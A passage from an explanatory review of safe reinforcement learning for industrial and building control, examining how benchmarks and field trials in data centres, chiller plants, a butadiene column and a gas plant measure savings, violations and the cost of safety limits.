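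A trained network predicts this failure share from a limited number of simulations, which the method concentrates near the boundary between passing and failing. The method then adds a safety margin based on the network's errors on 500 other policies. If the prediction plus the margin is at most 5%, the policy may run. If the prediction alone is above 5%, the owner rejects the policy. If only the margin pushes the total above 5%, the test is inconclusive and the plant stays with its PID or MPC controller.

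Jang and colleagues compare the method with 14 baselines, including PID, several forms of MPC, constrained learners and other tests of finished policies. The method's "false-go" rate, the share of approved policies that turn out to be unsafe, was 4.4%, compared with 8.6% for the best baseline. In the chemical plant alone, it was 5.1%. The method reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases.

These figures don't include profit, yield or energy use, so they measure none of the four quantities. They do provide one input for estimating the loss from caution, because whenever the test turns down a good policy, the owner forgoes its gain over the old controller. If the test abstained on 11.4% of policies like the second reactor's, which gains 5 units an hour, the average loss would be 0.57 units an hour per policy. The paper's "fallback burden" is also 11.4%, exactly the share without a definite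 decision, so it adds no information about the loss. It leaves out rejected policies, which count as definite decisions even though they also leave the plant with its old controller.

The definition of safety matters more to an owner than the difference between 4.4% and 8.6%. A policy with a violation rate of 40% would still score 0.8 and pass if the other two terms were zero. In practice, frequent violations would probably worsen the other terms too, but the score is much more lenient than the hard limits that Bloor and colleagues expect in process plants. The fallback can't be assumed safe either. Robust MPC, tested as a baseline, had a false-go rate of 11.2%, and PID had 22.3%.

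The guarantee holds only if the plant behaves as the contract describes. The false-go rate rose to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch and to 19.4% with a 30% mismatch. Regular recalibration lowered the rate at 30% mismatch to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend first running an approved policy in "shadow mode", where it proposes actions that the plant does not carry out.

### Robot benchmarks and the trade-off ratio

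Most published comparisons of constrained learners use simulated robots instead of plants, and they usually have no solver's optimum as a baseline. *GUARD*, for example, divides each algorithm's reward and violations by those of unconstrained TRPO. A low reward score therefore combines reward lost to the constraint with reward lost to poor learning, which *SafeOR-Gym* separates. *GUARD* also caps the reward score at 1, so a constrained learner that earns more reward than TRPO gets the same score as one that matches it. The constrained methods in *GUARD* all had a target of zero violations, and they cut violations considerably but rarely reached zero.

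With two results for every algorithm, it is tempting to combine them into one. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, divide the percentage of violations avoided by the percentage of reward lost:

ρ = [(C_B − C_A)/C_B] / [(R_B − R_A)/R_B].

SafeQIL learns from 40 human demonstrations of safe behaviour, without receiving the violation signal. It was tested on four simulated robot tasks. In the one where a robot had to drive to a goal, SafeQIL committed 30.4% fewer violations than SAC trained without a safety limit, and earned 80.8% less reward. Dividing the share of violations avoided by the share of reward lost gives a ρ of 0.38.

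The second reactor's frontier tests the ratio. Without a limit, the reactor's best policy earns 100 units an hour and is in violation for 600 minutes a day.

| Minutes above the limit per day | Best profit per hour | Violations avoided | Reward lost | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99 | 67% | 1% | 67 |
| 60 | 97 | 90% | 3% | 30 |
| 0 | 94 | 100% | 6% | 17 |

All three policies are the best possible for their budgets, yet the one with the loosest budget gets by far the highest ratio. This happens on any frontier that flattens as the budget grows. A higher ρ can therefore result from a better algorithm or just from a looser budget.

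The results of the human demonstrators in the robot study, who had no violations, illustrate the same point with real data. When a robot had to circle inside boundaries, the demonstrators earned 24.28, compared with 58.81 for SAC, which gives a ratio of about 1.70. SafeQIL had a ratio of 1.71 and a violation total of 29.28, while VICRL, a rival method, had a ratio of 1.78 and a violation total of 5.49. An owner with a hard limit on violations would have to reject both methods, even though their ratios are higher than the demonstrators'.

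The ratio fails in a task where a simulated car pushes an object. SAC earned a reward of only 1.50, with a violation total of 245. The demonstrators did better on both counts, earning 7.46 with no violations. Yet their "reward lost" is about −397%, and their ratio is −0.25, lower than that of every algorithm in the comparison. Dividing by SAC's small reward also inflates ordinary differences. SafeQIL's reward of −0.62 was about two points below SAC's, but this counts as a loss of 141%.

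Papadopoulos and Vouros also compute a cautious version of the ratio, which adds one standard deviation to the violations and subtracts one standard deviation from the reward. This penalises unstable algorithms, but it uses the same division and has the same faults.

*SafeOR-Gym* combines its two results differently. After rescaling both to a range from 0 to 1 within each task, it computes

S = α · reward − (1 − α) · violations

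for 101 values of α and favours the algorithm that comes out on top most often. The worst algorithm in the comparison sets the scale for violations. Suppose one learner has a rescaled reward of 0.8 and no violations, another has 0.9 and a violation total of 100, and a third has a total of 10,000. The second learner's violations shrink to 0.01 on the new scale, so it beats the first at every α above about 0.09, although it exceeds a budget of 25 four times over. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that the rescaling can favour algorithms with high rewards in this way.

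The demonstrators' results are more useful as a lower bound on the reward possible within the safety limits. In a task where a simulated car presses buttons, SAC earned 19.49, the demonstrators 14.11 and SafeQIL −3.81. The demonstrators broke no limit and earned only 5.4 points less than SAC, so the limits can account for at most 5.4 of the 23.3 points that SafeQIL lost relative to SAC. At least 17.9 points must come from what SafeQIL failed to learn.

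## Savings reported from working plants

Trials in working plants measure how much less energy or material the plant uses under the learned controller than under the old one. They don't measure the reward lost to a safety constraint, such as a temperature limit, because no plant owner will switch one off to find out.

### Two server rooms in China

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe trials from January to December 2024 in a large commercial data centre. The two test rooms, A and B, house the servers of a video-sharing website. In each room, ten or eleven cooling units blow air over chilled-water coils into "cold aisles", where the servers draw it in. Zhan and colleagues trained a control policy offline on 20 months of operating records for Room A and 15 months for Room B. Every five minutes, the policy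 sets each unit's fan speed and chilled-water valve opening.

The cold aisles must stay below 25 °C. This limit enters the policy's training only through a penalty in the reward,

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(T − 25)) − β₃ Σ o − β₄ Σ ln(1 + exp(T_out − ρ)).

Here f is a fan speed and o is a valve opening. The fan speed is cubed because a fan's power grows with the cube of its speed. T is a cold-aisle sensor reading, and T_out is the temperature of the air leaving a cooling unit. T_out has its own threshold, ρ. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive.

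The temperature penalty begins before the limit, so it works like a soft back-off. It is 0.05 at 22 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 3.05 at 28 °C. Cautious old controllers can make the learned policy cautious too, because Zhan and colleagues set each term's weight, β, to 1 divided by the term's average size in the records. At 25 °C, the penalty would be 14 times its usual size if the old controllers had held the aisles at 22 °C, but only 2.2 times if they had held them at 24 °C.

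The other safeguards were mostly procedural. The researchers tested candidate policies on old records and inspected their proposed actions before giving any of them control. The data centre's operator first let the policy control only four units in each room, while PID loops controlled the rest, then increased this to six units and later to all of them. The system also averaged each action with the previous four, which smooths out sudden changes.

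The existing controller was a set of separate PID loops, one for each cooling unit. To account for changes in server load, Zhan and colleagues measured the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Control | Period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5 May, 6.5 hours | 4.42% | 6.03% |
| PID | 6 May, 7.5 hours | 4.32% | 6.04% |
| Policy on 4 units | 7–9 May, 6.5 to 7.5 hours a day | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
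| Policy on 6 units | 23–29 September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Policy on all units | 24 hours in November (A), 55 hours from 30 October (B) | 3.40% | 4.85% |

The published saving of 14 to 21% comes from these results. The highest figures, 21% in Room A and 20% in Room B, come from the runs with all units, which Zhan and colleagues compared with the 7.5 hours of PID control on 6 May. In a longer test with closer dates, the policy ran four units in Room B from 17 June to 1 July, and PID ran them from 2 to 16 July. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load, and the difference grew as the load rose.

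The saving covers only the cooling units in the rooms, not the chillers that supply them. With the policy controlling all units, those in Room B drew about 30 kW instead of 36 kW, while the servers drew about 600 kW, so the saving is about 1% of the servers' consumption. The policy tends to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which could increase the load on the chillers and pumps. Zhan and colleagues compared the speed of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water before and after the policy took over all units, and found no noticeable change. A small increase in the chillers' own electricity use would not show up in these measurements.

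Zhan and colleagues report no violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation, with cold aisles well below 25 °C. In one 48-hour comparison, the aisles were slightly cooler than under PID, so the saving did not come from running closer to the limit. It probably came from better coordination, since several of the old loops held their fans at almost constant speed while the policy adjusted them continually.

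If a warmer aisle would have saved more fan energy, the policy missed some of the possible saving. Part of that loss would come from caution, because the penalty begins before the limit, and part from imperfect learning. Zhan and colleagues mention that the saving rose somewhat when they let the policy depart further from the old records, but they give no figures.

They also built a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where they could experiment freely. They set the limit there at 22 °C and multiplied the weight of the cold-aisle penalty by 5 and by 10. At low server load, cooling energy was 29.7% of server energy at the default weight, 29.4% at five times that weight and 31.0% at ten times. At high load, the figures were 26.9%, 27.5% and 26.1%. No run exceeded the limit.

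Zhan and colleagues conclude that the reward needs little tuning, but the result could also mean that the limit barely restricted the controller at any of the penalty weights tested. Each run lasted only six hours, and the heaviest penalty coincided with the highest energy use at low load but the lowest at high load, so the differences may be noise. The experiment also varied the penalty, not the limit. The data centre had a looser limit than the testbed but also different equipment, so comparing the two does not show how much the stricter limit reduced savings.

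Zhan and colleagues chose offline learning because they consider data centre simulators too inaccurate, and they write that policies trained in simulation have had hardly any success in real data centres. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes an exception. Meta has used AI to set the supply of cooling air in its data centres since 2021. Policies trained in a simulator cut supply fan energy use in one pilot region by an average of 20%, and water use by 4%.

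### From Google's data centres to alternate days

The best-documented earlier trials grew out of Google's work on its own data centres. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) recall that DeepMind and Google's 2016 system recommended cooling settings to human operators, and announce that its successor controls the cooling directly. According to DIGIT, the new system read thousands of sensors every five minutes and looked for actions that met its safety constraints with the lowest predicted energy use. The local control system then checked those actions.

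9to5Google reported that the improvement in energy used per ton of cooling grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. DataCentreNews UK reported that Google had restricted the system's optimisation range to protect safety and reliability, and expected the savings to grow with more data and a wider range. Google therefore accepted some loss of savings, but the rise from 12% to 30% does not measure that loss, because more data alone could have produced the rise.

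DeepMind and Google then adapted the method with Trane, a provider of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* covers two sites, a university and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each, the system controlled a chiller plant, which makes cold water for air conditioning. Every five minutes it set water temperatures and flows and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. Rules determined how many chillers ran, because a chiller must not switch on and off more than once in two hours and the learned model's predictions covered only 15 minutes.

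The researchers and facility managers wrote down 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements. At each step the system generated up to 100,000 actions that met all the constraints on actions. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the highest or lowest value of each constrained measurement for every action. For an upper limit u, an action passed only if

μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ their standard deviation. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C), and the average prediction is 44.2 °F. With a standard deviation of 0.5 °F the action passes, and with 1 °F it fails. The margin is therefore a back-off that narrows as the networks come to agree, which they normally do as data accumulate.

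This filter depends on accurate predictions, so the project kept several other safeguards. The building's own control system checked each action and could change it. Control returned to Trane's rules if no action passed the filter or if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount. Staff could also switch the learned controller off at any time, and only a person could switch it back on.

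The facility managers accepted a small amount of violation, but the researchers found it very hard to get them to put a value on it, so the system had no penalty weights for violations. It also had no violation budget of the kind used in a constrained Markov decision process. It tried to stay within every limit that its model could predict.

The baseline was Trane's rule-based controller, which engineers had tuned before the trial. The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's actions would not affect the other's results. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each group.

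The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. About one action in twenty was exploratory, and the researchers retrained the networks every day, so these figures already account for much of the reward lost to learning on the plant.

The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. The researchers suggest that in hot weather the equipment runs close to its maximum capacity, which leaves the controller fewer choices. Some of the savings came from shifting work to the cooling towers. The learned controller often ran them harder to supply the chillers with cooler water, which lowered the plant's total power use. Trane's rules kept that water at a fixed setpoint. An engineer could presumably recover some of this saving by replacing the fixed setpoint with a better rule.

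According to the paper's introduction, the savings were achieved "while satisfying system constraints", but in the detailed results the learned controller met the constraints on measurements most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did. Some of the violations occurred because the researchers and managers had written constraints too tight for either controller to meet.

### When the limits moved

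Some constraints changed during the Trane trials. Occasionally the constraints conflicted and left the learned controller with no permitted action. In other cases, the researchers noticed that the constraints barred the learned controller from actions that it would have chosen and that Trane's rule-based controller had taken. The researchers and Trane then relaxed the constraints.

Before those changes, the learned controller worked under stricter limits than its rival, so the comparison probably understated what it could have saved under equal limits. The changes are also the closest these trials come to testing how much a limit reduces savings, but the researchers report only the overall savings. Separate figures for the days before and after each change would have allowed a rough estimate, although the weather, the data and the software were changing too.

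At least one limit did restrict the controller. The supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F on the main sensor. A sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the main one, so the controller set that chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main reading up to exactly 45 °F. Because the controller went right up to the limit, a higher limit would probably have saved more energy. There is no similar evidence for the server rooms in China, where the aisles stayed well below 25 °C.

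If the main sensor was the faulty one and read 2 °F too low, as in the earlier back-off example, the water was really at 47 °F and nobody would have recorded a violation.

### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, tested a reinforcement learning algorithm on a distillation column in Yokkaichi that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR and later to ENEOS Materials. The policy adjusts two valves to keep the liquid in the column at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible instead of steam.

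According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers trained the policy in a simulator built from the plant's design information and checked its behaviour against old operating data. They then tested it on live data, with operators entering the proposed valve positions by hand, before connecting it to the plant. The companies kept the existing interlocks and other safety functions and prepared a plan for malfunctions. In Yokogawa's later account of the project, Takamitsu Matsubara, who helped to develop the algorithm, stresses the importance of building knowledge of process control into the reward. The interlocks thus protected the plant if the reward failed to guide the policy towards good operation.

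Before the policy took over, a team of experienced operators ran this part of the column because neither PID nor advanced process control had been able to. The policy ran it for 35 days (840 hours) in January and February 2022. All the product met the specification, but Yokogawa gave no percentage for the saving.

A year later Yokogawa (2023) reported that the test had resumed after a maintenance shutdown and had continued for almost a year. Steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control, and Yokogawa observed "no problems". The 40% is relative to the steam that operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use.

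In a later Yokogawa customer interview, *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff said that operators telephoned several times during the first 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not expected. Staff were not worried about safety, because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could return to normal control at any time. The policy keeps the level within 5% of its target, and staff would like to keep it within 2%.

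One operator explained that a person cannot operate both valves at once, while the policy can. Some of the 40% gain may therefore come from automating the task at all. The 40% was measured against a baseline with no working automatic controller, whereas the 13% was measured against rules that Trane's engineers had already tuned. The difference between the two figures is weak evidence of which learned policy was better.

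The two accounts of the long test also differ slightly. In 2023 Yokogawa stated that the same control model could remain in use after the shutdown, but the interview describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. If the interview is correct, the 840 hours and the year-long result come from different versions of the policy.

### The gas plant at Fadhili

The newest of these deployments is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated AI agents now control the plant's acid gas removal unit. In such a unit, a liquid containing amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then heats the liquid to drive off the gases so the plant can reuse the liquid.

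Yokogawa trained and evaluated the agents in a simulator before introducing them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep using that system's safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that these functions, including the interlocks, "remained fully intact". Neither account gives the limits on temperature, pressure or gas quality that the agents had to stay within.

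In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15% and power use fell by around 5%. Yokogawa also reports a more stable process and far less manual intervention. It said the detailed evaluation was still under way, and Engineer Live calls the results preliminary. The announcement does not specify the baseline, the length of the comparison or the number of violations.

The agents could use less amine and steam in such a unit in at least two ways. They may coordinate the equipment better while keeping the treated gas as clean as before, or they may let its sulphur content rise closer to the permitted limit because the old controllers had been cleaning the gas more than necessary. Both would be real savings within the same limit, but the second would come from a smaller safety margin. Measurements of the treated gas before and after the change would help distinguish them.

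The interlocks at Fadhili and Yokkaichi were in place before and after the learned controllers were installed, so the reported savings do not reflect any profit lost to them. Yokogawa does not report how often the interlocks acted, so the figures do not show whether the learned controllers rely on them more than the previous controllers did.

### What the savings measure

Every saving in these trials is a gain over the incumbent. None of the reports on the Chinese data centre, the Trane sites or Yokogawa's two plants includes an estimate of the optimum, and none compares the savings at two settings of the same limit. The savings therefore cannot show what safety cost. In terms of the four quantities,

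gain = (J_free − J_inc) − price of the constraint − loss to caution − learning shortfall.

A trial measures how much power a learned controller saves compared with the old one, but not how much extra power the safety limit requires. Suppose two data centres each replace a controller that uses 36 kW with a learned one that uses 30 kW, and that the best possible controller within the temperature limit would use 29 kW in both. Without the limit, the best possible controller would use 28 kW in the first and 20 kW in the second. The limit therefore adds 1 kW to the lowest possible power use in the first data centre and 9 kW in the second, yet both would report a saving of 17% with no violations.

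Developers can reply that an operator does not need the missing numbers. The 25 °C limit in the server rooms follows standard industry practice, butadiene must meet its specification before the plant can ship it, and building managers decide how cool their buildings should be. An operator who cannot change these limits has to choose between the old controller and the new one, and the gain over the old one is the right basis for that choice. Finding J_free would require running a plant without these limits, which nobody wants. Zhan and colleagues kept their riskier comparisons on the testbed because violations are unacceptable in a production data centre.

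This argument works well for deciding whether to install a controller. If the second reactor's owner is offered a policy that earns 5 units an hour more within the same limit, the 6 units lost to the limit don't affect whether to buy it. The owner needs to consider them when there is money for a further improvement, because the gain of 5 doesn't show which of the three losses is worth reducing.

Limits are also less fixed in practice than the argument assumes. In the Trane trials, the researchers and engineers spent considerable time revising the constraints to give the controller more room to save energy. Google planned to widen its system's range as the technology matured. Anyone making such a change needs to know how much each limit reduces the savings to decide which one to relax.

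A controller can save energy under an unchanged limit by running closer to it, which uses up margin that had another purpose. Suppose the old controller kept a server room at 21 °C and the new one keeps it at 24 °C. Both respect a limit of 25 °C, but if the cooling fails, the warmer room reaches the limit sooner and the staff have less time to react. In the 48-hour comparison in China, the cold aisles were slightly cooler under the learned policy, which is evidence against a smaller margin being the source of the savings there. The published figures for Fadhili do not show whether its savings came from a smaller margin.

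## Whether the comparisons are fair

Most of the results described so far raise two doubts. A 14% saving over old PID loops may mean that the new controller is good or that the loops were poor, and a controller may have avoided violations because it is safe or because the trial was short. Some published data help to resolve these doubts.

### Savings without a learner

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, separates 1-butene from a mixed feed by distillation. In late 2024 it gave the column's operators a dashboard that recommends operating conditions. The models behind it combine machine learning with equations for the process and draw on more than a million precalculated simulations. The operators review each recommendation and make the adjustments themselves. Chemical Processing reports that average daily steam use was 6% lower after the operators got the dashboard, and the product still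 met its specification.

No reinforcement learning was involved. Evonik's researchers say only that the 6% is "associated with" the dashboard, because a before-and-after comparison also picks up changes in feed and throughput. If the company had installed a learned controller at the same time, the 6% might have looked like evidence for reinforcement learning. When people run a column by experience, any method that calculates a better operating point can often save steam.

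Simulated buildings show the same effect. *ThermoForce* (2026) puts a learned model of a house inside a model predictive controller (MPC) and tests it on BOPTEST, a set of standard building simulators. Over three two-week periods, it cut discomfort by 33 to 84% and energy use by 4 to 9% compared with the simulator's built-in controller. Against another MPC that lacked part of the forecasting model, it was only competitive on energy. Most of the energy saving therefore seems to come from planning ahead, which both MPCs do.

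### Learned control against model predictive control

Liebeskind and colleagues test their learners and their MPC on the same BOPTEST house with the same comfort band, a comparison that most applied papers leave out. In the "weighted" rows below, each controller minimises energy plus discomfort, with discomfort given a weight of two, the largest of the study's twelve weights. In the "strict" rows, each controller avoids discomfort as far as its method allows. DDPG is an actor–critic algorithm, like SAC. The figures are averages over three two-week test periods.

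| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in PI controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weighted | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weighted | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weighted | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, strict | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, strict | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG with a multiplier, strict | 2.76 | 12.7 |

A paper that compared weighted SAC only with the PI controller could correctly report 16% less energy use and 78% less discomfort, but MPC with the same weight achieves reductions of 14% and 89%. The PI controller is also a weak baseline. Half of its discomfort occurs in the two hours after the comfort band changes, because it has no forecast of the band and does not heat the house in advance. An engineer could remove some of that discomfort by giving the PI controller a timetable.

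The energy difference of at most 2% between algorithms, reported earlier, applies only to the weighted controllers. Under the strict requirement, the learners use 20 to 22% more energy than MPC and still leave more discomfort. Part of this gap depends on the cap placed on the multiplier, which reached its limit of 100 in every training run because no controller can avoid every violation in this house.

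The comparison favours this MPC, which had advantages it would not have in a real house. It received exact forecasts of the weather and of the heat given off by the family for the next 24 hours, and the researchers had fitted its model to the simulator it controlled. It also estimated the temperatures of the walls and floor. The learned controllers received weather forecasts for only a few points in time, no forecast of the family's heat and no past data except their own last action. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) has the same imbalance, because MPC again had perfect forecasts. Its reinforcement learning systems had a significantly higher electricity cost than MPC and 24 kelvin-hours of discomfort. Discomfort may become noticeable at about 7.

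In process control, *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) compares three learning algorithms with an "oracle", a nonlinear MPC that has a perfect model and advance knowledge of every disturbance. The gap between the oracle's normalised return and a learner's was about 0.01 in a stirred-tank reactor but between 0.58 and 0.95 in a system of four connected water tanks. The learners used a software library's default settings, so tuning might narrow these gaps.

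One of the PC-Gym experiments adds a safety limit. The reactor must stay between 321 and 327 K while it follows a target concentration.

| Controller | Reported violation rate |
|---|---|
| DDPG without a penalty | 7.27% |
| DDPG with a penalty | 0.03% |
| Oracle | 0% |

The penalised learner's return was 0.016 below the oracle's, and Bloor and colleagues conclude that the learner could run less cautiously and still respect the limits. However, its reported violation rate of 0.03% doesn't seem to fit the paper's definition, which is the share of runs with any violation. The experiment appears to have had 50 runs, so a single bad run would give a rate of 2%. A rate of 0.03% does fit one bad time step out of 3,000 (50 runs of 60 steps). If the table counts steps, the penalised learner broke the limit in one run out of 50, and the learner without a penalty may have broken it in every run.

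Controllers in a field trial don't have perfect forecasts. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) used each method for about a month to adjust a heat pump's thermostat in the same occupied house in Indiana. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | Occupants' own setpoints | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
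|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Energy saved, corrected for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4 to 31%) | 20.9% (3 to 38%) |
| Energy saved, corrected for indoor temperature too | – | 11.3% (7 to 15%) | 8.0% (4 to 12%) |
| Predicted share of dissatisfied occupants | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The learner saved more energy than MPC before the researchers corrected for lower room temperatures, but less after the correction. By this rough estimate, lower temperatures produced about 60% of the learner's saving and about 40% of MPC's. Occupants reported discomfort three times under the learner. The difference between the two methods is not statistically clear under either correction. They also ran in different winters, MPC in 2023 and the learner in 2025.

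Return also leaves out installation work, which Mulayim and colleagues estimate at about six days for each additional house with the learner and nine with MPC. An owner with a thousand houses might accept a slightly lower saving to reduce that work.

Reinforcement learning has its strongest case against MPC when the process model is poor. In their survey of process systems, Bloor and colleagues describe a batch bioprocess in which a policy trained on an approximate model, then adapted to the true process, outperformed nonlinear MPC because it coped better with the model's errors. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a similar result for energy systems with realistic forecasts, although the MPC there was linear. Which method performs better therefore depends largely on how good a model the engineers can build, and a comparison that gives one side a perfect model cannot settle the question.

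### What zero violations prove

Zhan and colleagues recorded no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of data-centre cooling. Suppose violations happen independently at a constant rate of λ an hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T.

For 2,000 hours without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.0015 an hour, or about 13 a year. The true rate may be zero, but the record alone cannot rule out 13. The bound is 31 a year for the 840 hours at the Yokkaichi distillation column, and it would still be 3 after a full year without a violation. The two published data-centre runs in which the policy controlled every cooling unit lasted 24 and 55 hours. On their own, these runs give a bound of more than 300 a year.

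Safety functions must meet far stricter requirements. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, grades them by *safety integrity level* (SIL). For functions that work continuously or respond more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to confirm the upper end of the range |
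|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

For functions that respond less often, the standard limits the probability that they fail when needed, from below one in ten at SIL 1 to below one in ten thousand at SIL 4. Engineers can't test a new device for 340 years before using it, so they rely mainly on its design, regular testing and the known failure rates of its parts, but no such rates exist for the parts of a neural network.

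The cooling policy's bound of 0.0015 an hour is 150 times the loosest rate in the table, but this ratio doesn't measure how dangerous the policy is, because the two rates are for different events. The bound is for a server aisle passing 25 °C, which means the plant has left its normal operating range. The table gives rates of dangerous failures, where the protection would not act when the plant needs it.

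Plants often leave their normal range. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* describes a Romanian refinery that cut its alarms from more than two million a month to fewer than 50,000. The industry guideline it cites, EEMUA 191, recommends at most one alarm every ten minutes per operator in steady operation, which allows over 4,000 a month. Many of these alarms mean only that a measurement has drifted.

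The two kinds of event are related, as in the first reactor, which has an operating limit of 100 °C and a trip at 110 °C. Suppose the tank passes 100 °C 13 times a year, one in 50 of those excursions reaches 110 °C, and the trip fails one time in 100 when it is needed. The tank would then reach 110 °C and the trip would fail about once in 385 years. If a learned policy kept the same 13 breaches a year but half of them reached 110 °C, this would happen about once in 15 years. A paper would report the same number of breaches in both cases, so the size of the excursions matters as well.

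The calculation also assumes a constant violation rate, but violations cluster in heatwaves and after equipment failures and software updates, so two thousand hours of mild weather provide little information about a hot week.

Developers can answer that temperature records show how close the process came to the limit, as well as how often it crossed it. If the hottest reading in each hour averages 22.5 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, a limit of 25 °C is five standard deviations away, and ordinary disturbances will very rarely reach it. This is a good answer for ordinary disturbances, but it does not cover a failed pump, which may not occur once in 2,000 hours. Developers can also point out that nobody required the old PID loops to run for 300,000 hours without a violation. That is reasonable too, and it means the new controller's violations should be compared with the old controller's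 over similar hours.

### Leaving the simulator

A second PC-Gym experiment measures how policies perform outside the conditions they were trained on. Bloor and colleagues trained SAC and DDPG to hold a reactor's temperature while the feed temperature jumped to a random value between 330 and 370 K. They then tested each policy on jumps within that range and on one jump to 375 K.

| Policy | Average gap to the oracle, within the range | Gap at 375 K |
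|---|---|---|
| SAC | 77 | 525 |
| DDPG | 139 | 408 |

Five degrees outside the range, SAC lost its lead and its gap was seven times as large. It had learned to react strongly, and here it overreacted, causing the reactor's temperature to spike. A larger jump is harder for any controller, and the test used only one jump and one trained policy per algorithm. Still, the result shows that a ranking from the simulator can reverse on the plant.

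*Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* compares two agents that estimate the purity of a column's feed, testing both on one day of operation at a real plant. The agent trained on both simulation and 25 episodes of plant data did better on every measure than the agent trained only in simulation, which still beat a conventional supervised model. Neither agent controlled the column, so the test measures a loss of accuracy and provides no evidence about violations.

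The house in Indiana shows where such losses can come from. The learner planned how much power the heat pump should draw, but it could only send a temperature setpoint, and the actual power was sometimes very different. Its model used the temperature of the air returning to the heat pump, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. As the learner updated on these data, its model began to represent sunshine as a source of cooling. Mulayim and colleagues had trained the learner on the house's own records instead of a simulator, so training on real data does not remove every mismatch.

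Engineer Live writes that the agents at the Fadhili gas plant, unlike MPC or PID, can adapt to situations outside their training, but the article reports no test of this claim. In simulated tests by Jang and colleagues, wrong approvals became more common as the plant departed from its description, which is evidence against such adaptability in learned policies in general.

Some policies trained in simulators do work in real buildings and plants, as the results from Meta and Yokkaichi suggest. Mulayim and colleagues list a 30-day trial in a Swiss research building in which a simulator-trained policy saved 26 to 32% without loss of comfort. They also list a trial in Tennessee with cost savings of 11 to 21%. Those savings were calculated against a simulated baseline, so errors in the simulator can affect them even though the policy ran in a real house. The list does not include what the policies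 had saved in simulation, so the loss in transfer is unknown.

The Swiss trial also took place in one residential unit of a larger building. If a controller keeps one unit cooler, heat flows in through the walls from neighbouring units, and their heating covers part of the unit's heating load. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) states the general problem in its title, but the Swiss result may or may not have been affected.

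Successful trials are also a selected group, because a policy that fails in the simulator or in an early test seldom becomes a published deployment. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a survey, cites six works that tested reinforcement learning for process control on physical systems. It attributes the shortage of real applications to the extra engineering, complex algorithms, and unsolved problems with data needs, convergence and stability. Mulayim and colleagues knew of four earlier peer-reviewed studies with field tests in homes, which totalled 43 days. Neither count comes with the number of simulation studies that went no further, so we can't use them to calculate the share of projects that reach a plant.

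### Tuning, seeds and thresholds

Training the same algorithm twice can produce quite different policies, because the network's starting weights and the exploratory actions are random. A *seed* fixes these random choices, and researchers repeat training with several seeds to see how much the result varies. The PC-Gym benchmark used one seed for every algorithm. It reports how much a finished policy's return varies between runs, but not how much the return would vary if training were repeated with different seeds.

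Liebeskind and colleagues used five seeds. SAC-Lagrangian's discomfort averaged 7.5 kelvin-hours with a standard deviation of 3.3, and DDPG with a multiplier averaged 12.7 with a standard deviation of 6.0. The difference of 5.2 is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so five seeds are too few to say with confidence which is better.

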